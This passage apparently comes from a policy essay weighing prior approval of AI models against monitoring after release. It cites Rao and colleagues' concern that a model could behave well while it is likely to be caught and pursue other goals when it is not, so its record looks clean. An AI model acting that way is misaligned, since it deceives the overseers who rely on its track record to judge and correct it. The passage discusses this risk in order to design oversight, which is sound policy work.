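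Much of the disagreement depends on whether smaller failures would come before a catastrophe. If attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, monitoring may give enough warning. It may give none if an attacker succeeds at the first attempt, or if the danger comes from the model itself. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that a model could cooperate while it is likely to be caught and pursue other goals when it isn't. Such a model's record would look clean until it began pursuing those goals.

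The case for prior approval is stronger for harms that are both irreversible and likely to come without warning. No test can establish a probability as low as one in a billion, as opponents of prior approval rightly say, but an approving body could instead ask the developer to show either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards have withstood determined attacks by outsiders who were free to publish what they found. A developer that can show neither should not release the model, because a plan to monitor it would not make up for the missing evidence in the safety case. After approval, the developer could still release the model in stages and monitor its use, keeping the weights private so that it could withdraw the model.
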